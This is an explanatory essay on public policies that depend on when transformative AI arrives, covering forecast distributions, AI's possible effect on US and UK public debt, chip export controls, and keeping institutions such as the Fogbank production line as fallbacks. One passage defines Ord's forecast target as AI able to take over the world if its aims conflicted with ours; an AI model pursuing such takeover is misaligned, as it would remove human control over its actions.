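# Keeping Institutions as Insurance When Policy Depends on the Arrival Date of Transformative AI

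## What it means for a policy to depend on when AI arrives

Some public policies make sense only if artificial intelligence (AI) becomes very capable and people start using it by a certain date. A government may close an office because it expects software to do the office's work within a few years. It may borrow more because it expects AI to speed up economic growth and make the debt easier to repay. Either decision could turn out well, but if the technology arrives ten years later than planners assumed, the office will be gone, the debt will have grown, and how well the government copes will depend heavily on what it kept in reserve.

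*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. The term would cover AI that did nearly all of a country's office work, so that school leavers could no longer expect to earn a living that way, but not a program that drafts a town hall's letters. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed the comparison in 2016. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that forecasters often make the definition measurable, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

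Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so an honest forecast spreads probability across a range of years. This spread is called a *timeline distribution*. A builder might similarly give a house a 10% chance of being finished by March, a 50% chance by June, and a 10% chance of being finished only after Christmas.

A *timeline bet* is a policy whose benefits depend on whether AI arrives, and people use it, before or after a certain date. A family makes the same kind of bet when it gives notice on its flat for the end of June because June was the builder's middle guess for when its new house would be ready.

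An *institutional fallback* is an organisation, skill, data source, legal power or reserve that somebody keeps so that a function can continue if a timeline bet fails. Hospitals, for example, keep paper charts, and nurses who know how to fill them in, in case the computers go down. The charts cost a little every year, even though most years nobody needs them.

### Ability, use and benefit

People who say that AI will "arrive" in some year may mean when it can do a task, when an institution uses it for that task, or when the public sees the benefit. Suppose that in 2027 an AI model can check a tax return as well as an inspector can. The tax office may need until 2030 to buy the system, connect it to old records, settle who is legally responsible for an assessment and retrain its staff. Taxpayers may not get faster refunds until 2032. A minister who dismisses the inspectors in 2027 could therefore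 be doing so three years before the office can use AI in their place and five years before the public benefits.

Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and workflows, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. They cite electricity as a historical example, since productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it.

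They also say that this lag is a poor forecast for AI. Cloud software reaches customers almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough system could help with its own installation. But trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than a tax office handing over its assessments. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge work from AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He thinks the first kind will take longer than that to spread. On his view, an institution could still be installing one generation of AI when a far stronger one appears.

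In late 2026, there was a wide gap between what AI could do and the benefit it had brought. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four economists at the Federal Reserve Board (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as an example of AI tools speeding up research. In a 2025 survey described by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts had given only a 30% chance that AI would solve any of the seven by 2040. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic in which the estimated speed-up from AI in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Lifland and colleagues suspect that employees overestimate the gain, but the bias would have to be growing to explain the trend.

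As for benefits, US output per hour worked in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). This is close to the 2.2% average for the current business cycle that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported earlier in the year. Productivity grew faster in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6% according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), but quarterly rates vary widely. The rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, and growth over the following year was about average.

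Shallow use explains much of this. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They judge that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far, and they attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes older than generative AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and also found adoption widespread but shallow, with measured gains smaller than those executives perceive.

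FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), however, reports that output per hour in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. According to EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, the acceleration began while AI investment was still small, so AI probably wasn't its only initial cause, but it may be contributing by now. The national figure averages software firms with restaurants and building sites, so a planner can't use it to tell whether AI could run a particular office. It does show that AI's success on hard problems has not yet produced the broad growth that a debt policy, for example, would rely on.

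### What the forecasters expect, and of what

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should hold "short" or "long" timelines. His first reason is that well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence, give very different dates, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that the others are judging less well. His second reason is that many of these people are individually unsure. Even those known for predicting early dates have a long tail of late ones in their full probability distributions.

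Ord's median estimate for the arrival date is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years from the time of writing. He is forecasting AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Ord's main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. By Ord's account, the forecast's most likely year is 2028, its median is 2030, and its 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord splits the probability by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later.

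Ord calls the event in this split transformative AI, but the curve he takes it from is about when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ministries and hospitals may not be using the system by then, and the public is even less likely to have felt its effects.

Kokotajlo's dates have since moved in both directions. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that he had pushed them back. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works with Eli Lifland and others, brought them forward again. His median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. This milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than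 stop using AI for software engineering. Their medians for expert-level AI came forward by about a year and a half. If the 2030 median that Ord quotes predates the April update, the 28% for the current presidential term is now too low to represent Kokotajlo's view.

The August update from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved the dates slightly earlier again. They estimate that real progress is at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also became somewhat more confident, because extrapolations from three measures (the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up it gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue) gave about the same date. This counts slightly against Ord, since agreement between methods is a reason to narrow a distribution. The reason is weak here because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and concede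 that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Halstead instead lowered the model's probability of an automated coder, from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

In August they also began to assume in their forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A planner needs odds that account for delays, so these dates are better treated as the early end of a forecast than as its centre.

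| Forecast | Event | Central date | What it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Ability |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2030 | Ability |
| Kokotajlo, in Ord's essay | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | Ability |
| Metaculus forecasting site, early 2026 | General AI, by the site's own fairly low bar | About 2033 | Ability |
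| Ord | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of technological progress | 2038 | Ability and wide effect |
| Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI, in Ord's essay | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Ability, and on a natural reading use |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 | Ability |

The researchers' survey, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, also asked about "full automation of labor", and the median answer was 2116. Sarma and colleagues lean in one place towards reading the 69-year gap between the two answers as the time society needs to adopt the technology. Elsewhere they list it as a framing effect, in which a change of wording changes the answer. The second reading seems safer, and it is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one median.

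### Why a single year misleads a planner

A forecaster who says "2030" may mean that the chance of the forecast event having happened passes 50% in that year. Ord observes that most listeners hear something like "in three to five years" and start to complain when the year passes without the event. The most likely year is no better as a summary. Kokotajlo's probability curve peaks in 2028, but it gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then.

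Consider a minister who closes an agency now and counts on AI to do its work by January 2033, when the next presidential term ends. Kokotajlo's figures give a 63% chance that expert-level AI exists by then (28% by January 2029, plus 35% during the following term). If the government needs four years to turn a capable model into a working service, the AI has to exist by January 2029, and the chance falls to 28%. The odds for a given agency could be better, because plenty of public work doesn't need AI that matches the best experts at everything. But Kokotajlo is known for forecasting early dates, and even his median of 2030 doesn't make 2033 a safe date to plan around.

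A broad distribution over arrival dates doesn't justify planning for whichever credible year suits the budget. Ord compares a planner who does this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider that outcome credible.

Uncertainty about when AI will arrive also doesn't justify waiting until the experts agree. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is about to arrive, when only the crudest responses will be left. If a ministry freezes hiring "until the picture is clearer", experienced staff keep retiring, and after some years the ministry has closed the function without anyone having decided to. If it leaves everything in place, it keeps paying for work that AI may already do better. Some decisions can reasonably wait for evidence. Sarma and colleagues include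 labour and education policy among these, because economic effects build up slowly enough to observe. Whether a decision about a particular office can wait depends on how fast someone could rebuild that office.

### Bets on early arrival and bets on late arrival

Cutting staff in the hope that AI will replace them is a bet that AI will come soon. That hope accompanied some of the US federal cuts of 2025. Ord gives a less obvious example, the US export controls on advanced chips. They deny China computing power in the short run, but they also push it to build its own chip industry. The first effect matters most if transformative AI comes within a few years. But if it comes in 2035, China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips, and the controls may well have backfired. Ord writes that the White House considered this when it drafted the controls but focused on shorter timelines.

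Bets on late arrival attract less notice because they look like ordinary administration. A health service that pays for ten years of specialist training is betting that patients will still need those specialists when they finish. A pension forecast that extends today's wage trends to 2060 leaves out transformative AI, but few of the officials who approve it would say they had taken a view on when it will arrive.

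Such bets can still be good. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have any real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the risk of being too late cuts the book's expected value by a fifth. That is a small loss for a project that was several times better than the next best option. He thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that people who work on AI safety for a living have made the opposite mistake by moving from hedging against early AI to betting on it, though he says he can't see enough of their work to be sure.

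## Writing down what the policy assumes

Officials who bet on an AI date seldom write the bet down, and some of them don't know they have made one. Five statements are usually enough to bring it into the open:

1. What AI must do, described as a task whose success an outsider could check.
2. The year by which it must be doing that task.
3. How long the institution needs to adopt it. Subtracting this delay from the deadline gives the date by which the AI has to exist.
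4. What the policy gains if all this happens, and what else has to go right.
5. Who loses, and how much, if AI comes late, comes early or never comes.

Suppose a court service plans to stop training interpreters in 2027 because software will translate its hearings. By 2032, when half the present interpreters will have retired, the software must interpret live testimony in forty languages well enough for appeal judges to accept the record. Buying the system, testing it and changing the rules of evidence will take three years, so suitable software has to exist by 2029. The gain is the training budget, and it depends on parliament passing the new rules. If the software comes late, defendants wait in custody for hearings that nobody can interpret. If it comes early, the court saves money and the interpreters lose their jobs sooner. If it never comes, the court must rebuild a profession whose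 teachers have left. With the plan written down, a minister can see that it depends at least as much on parliament as on the software, and that the translation may well be the easier part.

The next step is to ask whether the policy would still be right if AI came in 2045, which is late but not eccentric, since it is Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work. The training freeze fails this test because the courts would go more than a decade without enough interpreters, so it is a timeline bet. A plan to make clear audio recordings of every hearing passes because good recordings help with appeals anyway. It is not a timeline bet, even if the ministry advertises it as preparation for AI.

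A policy that fails the 2045 question may still be a good one, but someone has to defend the arrival date it assumes. That question identifies only policies that depend on early arrival. To check whether a pension forecast or a ten-year training course depends on late arrival, the date to try is 2028.

### Public debt as a bet on AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares Congress's budget projections, expects US federal debt held by the public to rise from 101% of annual national output (gross domestic product, or GDP) in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Congress could raise taxes or cut spending, or it could do neither and hope that AI makes the economy grow fast enough to shrink the debt relative to GDP.

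Few people who hope for this give a date, but Elon Musk did in an interview that Pringle (2025) reported. He guessed that within three years the output of goods and services would grow faster than the money supply, after which interest rates might fall to zero and the debt would be "a smaller problem than it is". Bove (2026) notes in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* that the trust fund for Social Security, the state pension, could run out in 2032, and the one for Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, a year later. Congress would therefore start to need the extra growth long before 2056.

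Each year the ratio of debt to GDP changes by roughly the primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments) plus the debt ratio multiplied by the interest rate minus the growth rate. In a country with debt of 100% of GDP, a primary deficit of 2% of GDP, and interest and growth both at 4%, the debt ratio rises by 2 points a year. If AI lifts growth to 5%, the ratio rises by 1 point a year. But if interest rates also rise to 5%, the ratio again rises by 2 points a year, unless the extra growth also narrows the primary deficit.

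In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) use four scenarios to work out how faster growth would affect the CBO's projection if Congress changed nothing. They measure AI's effect by total factor productivity, the output a business gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. The CBO already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, and each scenario adds to that. Dynan and colleagues don't say how likely any of the scenarios is.

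| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
| Lost jobs and new jobs | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, labour force participation down 1 | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |
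| Permanent displacement | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49% of GDP lower |

Under shared growth, the economy ends up 16% larger than it otherwise would, and debt reaches 136% of GDP instead of 175%. This removes about half of the projected rise but leaves debt far above today's level.

Unequal growth is better for the Treasury, because the richest fifth pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households. Dynan and colleagues assume the same figure for lost jobs. That is probably too favourable, because they left out the extra benefits that people without work would claim.

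The permanent displacement scenario has twice the extra growth but no further reduction in debt, because all the new income goes to capital, which is taxed at an estimated rate of only about 15%. If workers in the richest fifth shared in that income, debt would be lower than projected by 94% of GDP, which would put it below today's level. In these projections, who receives the income and how Congress taxes it therefore matter about as much as whether the extra growth is half a point or a full point.

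### Why part of the gain may be illusory

Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". In the shared-growth scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from non-interest federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. Higher revenue relative to GDP contributes only 2 points. The other 7 come from the existing debt being smaller relative to a larger economy, after allowing for higher interest rates.

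Spending lags partly because of the law and partly because of how the CBO makes projections. Social Security payments to people who have already retired follow prices, so they don't rise when AI raises wages. The CBO projects that the budgets Congress sets each year, for areas such as defence, roads and research, will follow inflation for the first ten years. In the shared-growth scenario, these budgets fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

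Congress has not behaved like this. Defence spending has shown no trend as a share of GDP for three decades, and the other annually set budgets have shown none for six decades. If Congress kept all spending apart from interest in step with GDP, only 9 of the 39 points would be left. That is an extreme case, since existing pensions follow prices by law, but it shows how much of the gain depends on restraint by future politicians.

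The same thing happens in British projections. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official fiscal forecaster, includes a scenario in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) in which total factor productivity grows by 1.3% a year instead of 1%. This lowers debt by about 120% of GDP by 2075–76. When the OBR assumes instead that spending before interest keeps its share of GDP, most of the improvement disappears. Laura Gardiner, the OBR's chief of staff, points out in the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) that public spending mostly kept pace with growth in the second half of the twentieth century.

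The fourth statement of the debt bet should therefore include a promise that later governments will save most of the money. Even if AI arrives on time and does everything its supporters expect, the debt could keep rising if voters want the money spent on better hospitals.

### What an AI boom would cost the budget

Dynan and colleagues project total debt over thirty years. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, project the annual deficit over ten years and assume a larger boost, a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity. If that rise worked like an ordinary boom, the deficit would fall from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. The effects they expect from AI in particular would offset more than half of this improvement. Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way...*, puts the offset at half to two thirds, which would leave a deficit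 of 4% to 5% of GDP.

If AI improves diagnosis and treatment, fewer people will die early and more will draw a pension and use Medicare, which would raise government spending. Harris and colleagues estimate that a highly disruptive scenario could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036. Better medicine could also make care cheaper, so the net effect on the budget might go either way. In earlier work on old-age programmes alone, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025) found that AI could raise the 2044 deficit by 1.63% of GDP or cut it by 0.82%, depending on its effects on death rates, the price of care and demand for care.

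A more familiar worry is that AI could shrink the tax base. The US taxes wages more heavily than profits, so the government collects less from each dollar that moves from workers to owners. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* gives the top federal rates as 37% on wages, 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains. The OBR modelled an extreme version of this shift for Britain, in which wages fall from 40% of GDP to 20% over 45 years while GDP stays the same. Tax revenue ends up nearly 4% of GDP lower, because the average effective rate is 46% on wages and 27% on profits.

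People who lose their jobs and stop looking for new ones pay less tax and are more likely to need food assistance or disability benefits. In Harris and colleagues' disruptive scenarios, about 6 million fewer people are in work by 2036. Bove compares this to the job losses from Covid-19, except that these would probably be permanent.

Interest rates may rise because companies building data centres compete with the government for the same savings. Harris and colleagues put the extra cost of servicing the debt at about $60 billion by 2036. Dynan and colleagues follow the CBO in assuming that rates rise by about as much as productivity growth. If rates stayed the same, debt in their shared-growth scenario would be lower by a further 12% of GDP.

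Defence is the last of the five. If rival countries use AI to strengthen their armed forces, the US may spend more to stay ahead, perhaps $350 billion over the decade, or an average of $35 billion a year. Even with the extra interest added, this is small compared with an annual gain of $2.2 trillion, so most of the loss must come from longer lives, lost jobs and the narrower tax base.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, modelled how government debt would vary with the support given to displaced workers. It assumed that productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* reports that debt in 2035 would then be about 100% of GDP if people who lost jobs found new ones, compared with 118% without an AI surge. If many people left the labour force and each received about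 $5,500 a year, roughly what an unemployed worker gets now, debt would reach 108%. If each received about $42,000, close to the average value of retirement benefits, it would reach 112%.

Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, goes too far in reading this as a warning that AI can fix the debt only if Washington abandons displaced workers. The scenario in which debt levels off has little lasting displacement to begin with, and even the most generous support leaves debt 6 points below the baseline. But the Budget Lab's scenarios depend on US productivity growing 2.5% a year for five years, and it isn't yet growing that fast.

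On revenue alone, the results are less encouraging. In a separate Budget Lab exercise, GDP grows by 3.3% a year while labour's share of income falls, and the government collects an extra $216 billion in 2030, about a tenth of the deficit the CBO expects. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, estimates that an extra point of productivity growth would bring in $834 billion a year by 2036, about a fifth of the $4.4 trillion deficit it projects under current policies. By the magazine's figures, that deficit is about 9.5% of GDP, much worse than the 6% that Harris and colleagues start from. Anyone who writes down a bet that growth will ease the debt should therefore state the baseline deficit as well as the expected gain.

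### The case for counting on growth

Optimists can reply that these models assume too small a boost from AI. Shared growth makes the economy only 5% larger after ten years. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) cites projected boosts by 2034 of around 10% from JPMorgan, 15% from Goldman Sachs and 20% from PwC. These appear to refer to the size of the economy, and if so, even the lowest is twice as large. Harris and colleagues find that the growth rate affects the deficit far more than any other variable, so a big enough boom could outweigh the offsetting costs.

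The boom does not have to be unprecedented either. According to Semafor's *Can AI bail the US out of its debt hole?*, economic advisers in the Trump administration think that growth of 3% a year is more than enough to shrink the debt over time. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?* says it would take annual growth "in the fours". The internet boom of the 1990s helped cut the deficit by roughly 60% between 1992 and 2002, though the fiscal gains wore away within a decade. Capital gains taxes brought in much of the extra revenue, so income that goes to capital can still reach the Treasury, at least while share prices are rising.

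Congress can also change the tax code. Dynan and colleagues' permanent-displacement scenario cuts debt by 49% of GDP if the new income is taxed lightly and by 94% of GDP if it is taxed at the top fifth's average rate. Optimists can reasonably argue that a Congress facing mass unemployment and huge profits would tax the profits. Dynan and colleagues agree that higher taxes on capital would make a substantial difference, though they would reduce investment somewhat. They worry that if politicians wait until the shift is certain, the people who gain from it may be powerful enough to block higher taxes.

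A more radical argument assumes full automation. A commentary from the US think tank CEPR points out that fears about deficits and ageing are fears of scarcity, of too few workers producing too little. If AI did all the work, the economy could produce more than people were able to buy, and a government could print money to cover its deficit without causing inflation. This reasoning seems broadly right for a fully automated economy, and the budget models offer little evidence against it. Their most dramatic scenario adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth, far less than the tenfold acceleration in growth that some forecasters use to define transformative AI.

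But a government relying on that argument needs nearly complete automation to be in use across the economy before its creditors lose patience. That assumes much more than an AI model that can match experts. Some of the optimists' own forecasts are also less comforting than they first appear. The Daily Economy's *AI Won’t Fix America’s Looming Debt Crisis* reports that Vanguard's chief economist, Joe Davis, gives AI up to a 50% chance of preventing a debt-driven malaise, which is poor odds for a plan with no alternative. A forecaster in Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies* thinks it most likely that AI lifts US growth to an average of 3% through 2040. Debt would still reach about 120% of output by the late 2030s in that case, and 180% if AI disappointed.

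Doing nothing about the debt is a timeline bet, defensible only if AI comes fairly soon. If the half-point boost began only in 2045, the economy would be about 5% larger than projected by the mid-2050s, which on its own would lower a debt ratio of 175% to 167%. The trust funds would have run out more than a decade before the boost began. A government that repairs its finances anyway can treat an AI boom as a bonus.

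Dynan and colleagues also give an example of a policy that passes. They suggest bringing back a small, modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress could expand if AI displaced many people, perhaps through an automatic trigger. The original federal programme paid for retraining and topped up the wages of some older workers who had taken lower-paid jobs, but it stopped accepting newly displaced workers in 2022. Trade and ordinary technology will keep displacing workers, so the new version would be useful even if AI came in 2045 or never.

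### Britain and the temptation to wait

Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks British politicians are already using AI as an excuse. The Office for Budget Responsibility projects unsustainable debt every year, and Bourne complains that politicians do nothing about it. Now they can tell themselves that AI will raise tax receipts and make the National Health Service more productive. The Labour government has talked of a "£45 billion jackpot" from AI in public administration alone.

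In an earlier article, also carried by the Cato Institute, Bourne wrote that only a significant boost to growth could realistically save welfare states funded from current taxes, and named AI as a possible source. But Bourne objects to building a budget on that growth. Under Britain's "triple lock", the state pension rises each year by whichever is highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5%. If AI raises wages, pensions rise automatically, so the government has already committed part of any windfall. Longer lives would add to the bill unless people also worked longer, and government may adopt AI more slowly than business because it has no profit motive.

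The OBR's figures give the hope some support. It projects that health spending will rise from 8% of GDP in 2030–31 to 13% in 2075–76, partly because productivity in health care lags behind the rest of the economy. If technology or strict cost control removed that extra pressure, health spending would reach only about 9%. That saving of about 4% of GDP would roughly offset the tax loss in the OBR's extreme wage scenario.

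But David Miles of the OBR told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that holding debt steady would take productivity growth of about 2.1% or 2.2% a year, and that governments would "have to not spend it all". The OBR's baseline is 1.4%, and growth since the financial crisis has been about 0.5%. Its central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade, within a range from less than 0.1 to 0.8. Only the top of that range would raise the baseline to the required rate, and the baseline already includes some gains from AI.

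The OBR also estimates that the government could keep debt at 95% of GDP in the mid-2070s by improving its primary balance by 3.8% of GDP from 2031–32 and maintaining that improvement. If it waited until the early 2050s, it would need an improvement of 8% of GDP. If AI comes late, the larger adjustment would therefore fall on taxpayers and people who rely on public services in the 2050s, when most of today's ministers will have retired. Bourne accepts that waiting for AI might work, but expects a "harsher, faster and nastier fix" if it doesn't.

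### Chip controls, which may help or harm depending on the date

A late AI boom would still help public finances somewhat, but it might turn US controls on exports of advanced chips to China from useful to harmful. The controls work as intended only if AI becomes decisive for national power before Chinese factories catch up and China no longer depends on foreign chips. The US and its allies would then have far more computing power when it matters most. If AI becomes decisive later, the US will have spent years giving China a reason to build its own chip industry.

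Toby Ord thinks the controls may well have backfired by 2035, and adds in the essay for Forethought that China may also have invaded Taiwan by then, which would cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Both together would be worse than either alone, because the West would be short of chips just when China had learned to make its own.

Supporters of the controls have good replies. China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began in 2022, so the controls are responsible only for speeding it up, by an amount nobody can measure with much confidence. The world would also be least prepared if transformative AI arrived early, so Ord recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. The benefit of a lead in computing power during a few dangerous years could far outweigh the later harm from a stronger Chinese chip industry.

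Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, however, so he puts more than half of the probability after 2035. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI arrives while the controls still help and a 60% chance that it arrives after they have begun to do harm. The policy is then worth having only if the gain in the first case is more than one and a half times the loss in the second. Somebody who fears a Chinese lead in AI above everything else will think the gain easily exceeds that, but somebody who expects chip factories to matter for decades may not.

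The government can lift export controls quickly, but that won't close the factories Chinese firms have built in the meantime. If, when it drafted the controls, the White House had written down the year it expected China to catch up, later administrations could compare that date with the progress of Chinese factories and tell whether the controls were running out of time to work.

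## Deciding which institutions could not be rebuilt in time

A government can decide in an afternoon to reopen an office it closed, but the office may need years before it works again. *Rebuild time* is how long it takes to restore a function after its institution has closed. *Warning time* is the time between learning that a bet on AI's arrival date is failing and needing the lost function. An institution is a candidate for keeping when its rebuild time is longer than its warning time, because the government would discover its mistake too late to restore the function before it was needed.

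If the court service stops training interpreters and suitable translation software does not exist by 2029, it will have three years before it runs short of interpreters in 2032. If it then needs a year to find teachers and four years to train interpreters, the first of them would start work in 2034, two years too late. The course is therefore a candidate for keeping. The service would not need to keep its typists as insurance if an agency could supply new ones within a month.

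Warning time is easy to overestimate because it starts only when somebody with the power to reopen the course accepts that the software is late. The minister who closed the course may be slow to do so.

Governments could not afford to keep every institution that passes this test, so they have to ask four more questions. One is whether people will need the institution's function with or without transformative AI. People will need courts to settle disputes either way, but they will need schools for taxi drivers only until taxis are self-driving.

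It also matters whether the AI needs the institution to supply data or check its work. AI weather models learn from decades of past observations, so a government that closed its weather stations would eventually damage the forecasts that were supposed to replace them. An agency that has laid off its experts will struggle to notice when the AI doing their work goes wrong, a problem that law professor Michael Karanicolas raises in The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*.

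A fallback is also of little use if it would fail from the same cause as the AI. If a fire destroyed the data centre running a hospital's AI, the hospital could still use paper charts, but not a second AI system housed in the same data centre. Staff who have forgotten how to work without AI are also a poor fallback.

The last question is whether the *carrying cost*, the yearly cost of keeping the fallback, is small compared with the loss the fallback would prevent.

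### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a US nuclear warhead carried on submarines. The US made it in the 1980s and then stopped. It later dismantled the factory, except for a small pilot plant, when nobody planned to refurbish the warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, began a programme to make them last another 20 to 30 years and needed Fogbank again.

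The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, explains why this was hard. The NNSA had kept few records of how to make the material, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. The agency knew this and sensibly planned to open a new factory by March 2005, which allowed two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, it would practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make.

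All three parts of the plan went wrong. The factory, the first new manufacturing building at the Y-12 site in Tennessee for 30 years, opened about a year late because the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and a late dispute over safety rules added more work. The NNSA stopped funding the pilot work after 2003 because other warheads had priority, then resumed it in 2004 but did less than planned. It had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The agency's own review of an earlier warhead programme lists "we did it before so we can do it again" as an assumption that is often wrong.

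In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them by September, when the first refurbished warhead was due, and the agency finished that warhead a year late. GAO put the cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas and its technicians ready during the delay.

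The NNSA had about seven years' warning, from 2000 to September 2007. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) dates successful production to spring 2008, so the rebuild took about eight years.

The bad batches lacked an impurity that a later step in production depended on. The original purification process had left some of it in, but the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had never recorded this or controlled for it, and the new factory's better purification removed it. Complete records of the old process might not have helped much, since nobody had known that the impurity mattered. A factory that had never closed would probably have gone on making good Fogbank.

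Some of those involved dispute that the US lost any knowledge. In a reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA denied having forgotten the recipe. It blamed the difficulty of starting complex production from nothing, which retirements had made worse, and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. In a separate post, the Center objects to a newspaper's claim that the delays confirmed fears of eroding expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which cites the impurity explanation from a Los Alamos journal, argues that the government only had to give Fogbank some priority.

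The audit partly supports these critics. The factory's late opening matches the warhead's delay almost exactly, so better management could probably have finished the rebuild in time. But anyone estimating a rebuild time should assume ordinary management, with money moving to other projects and people arguing about safety. An official quoted by Lewis (2008) on the blog Arms Control Wonk warned against underestimating how hard it is to stop a production process and resume it many years later.

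### What else a closure destroys

Training takes years even when the teachers are still there. A physicist quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says it takes 5 to 10 years to become truly productive at designing nuclear weapons. The laboratory runs a three-year course, and the head of its theoretical design division is one of the instructors. If the experienced designers all left, the laboratory might need 5 to 10 years to develop new teachers and another 5 to 10 for them to train their students. Ron Cosimi, a retired nuclear test director, says knowledge of testing used to go "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone".

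Buildings and equipment are easier to replace than experienced people, but replacing them can still be slow. The Fogbank factory opened about six years after the NNSA began the programme that needed it, even though it was on an existing site and an agency was already in charge.

A gap in a series of data is permanent. If a statistical office closes in 2028 and reopens in 2031, it can hire new staff and resume its employment surveys, but it can't go back and survey people in 2029. The missing years might be the ones in which AI began to displace office workers. The government would then have lost one of its main ways of seeing whether its other bets were failing, and would have less warning if any of them failed.

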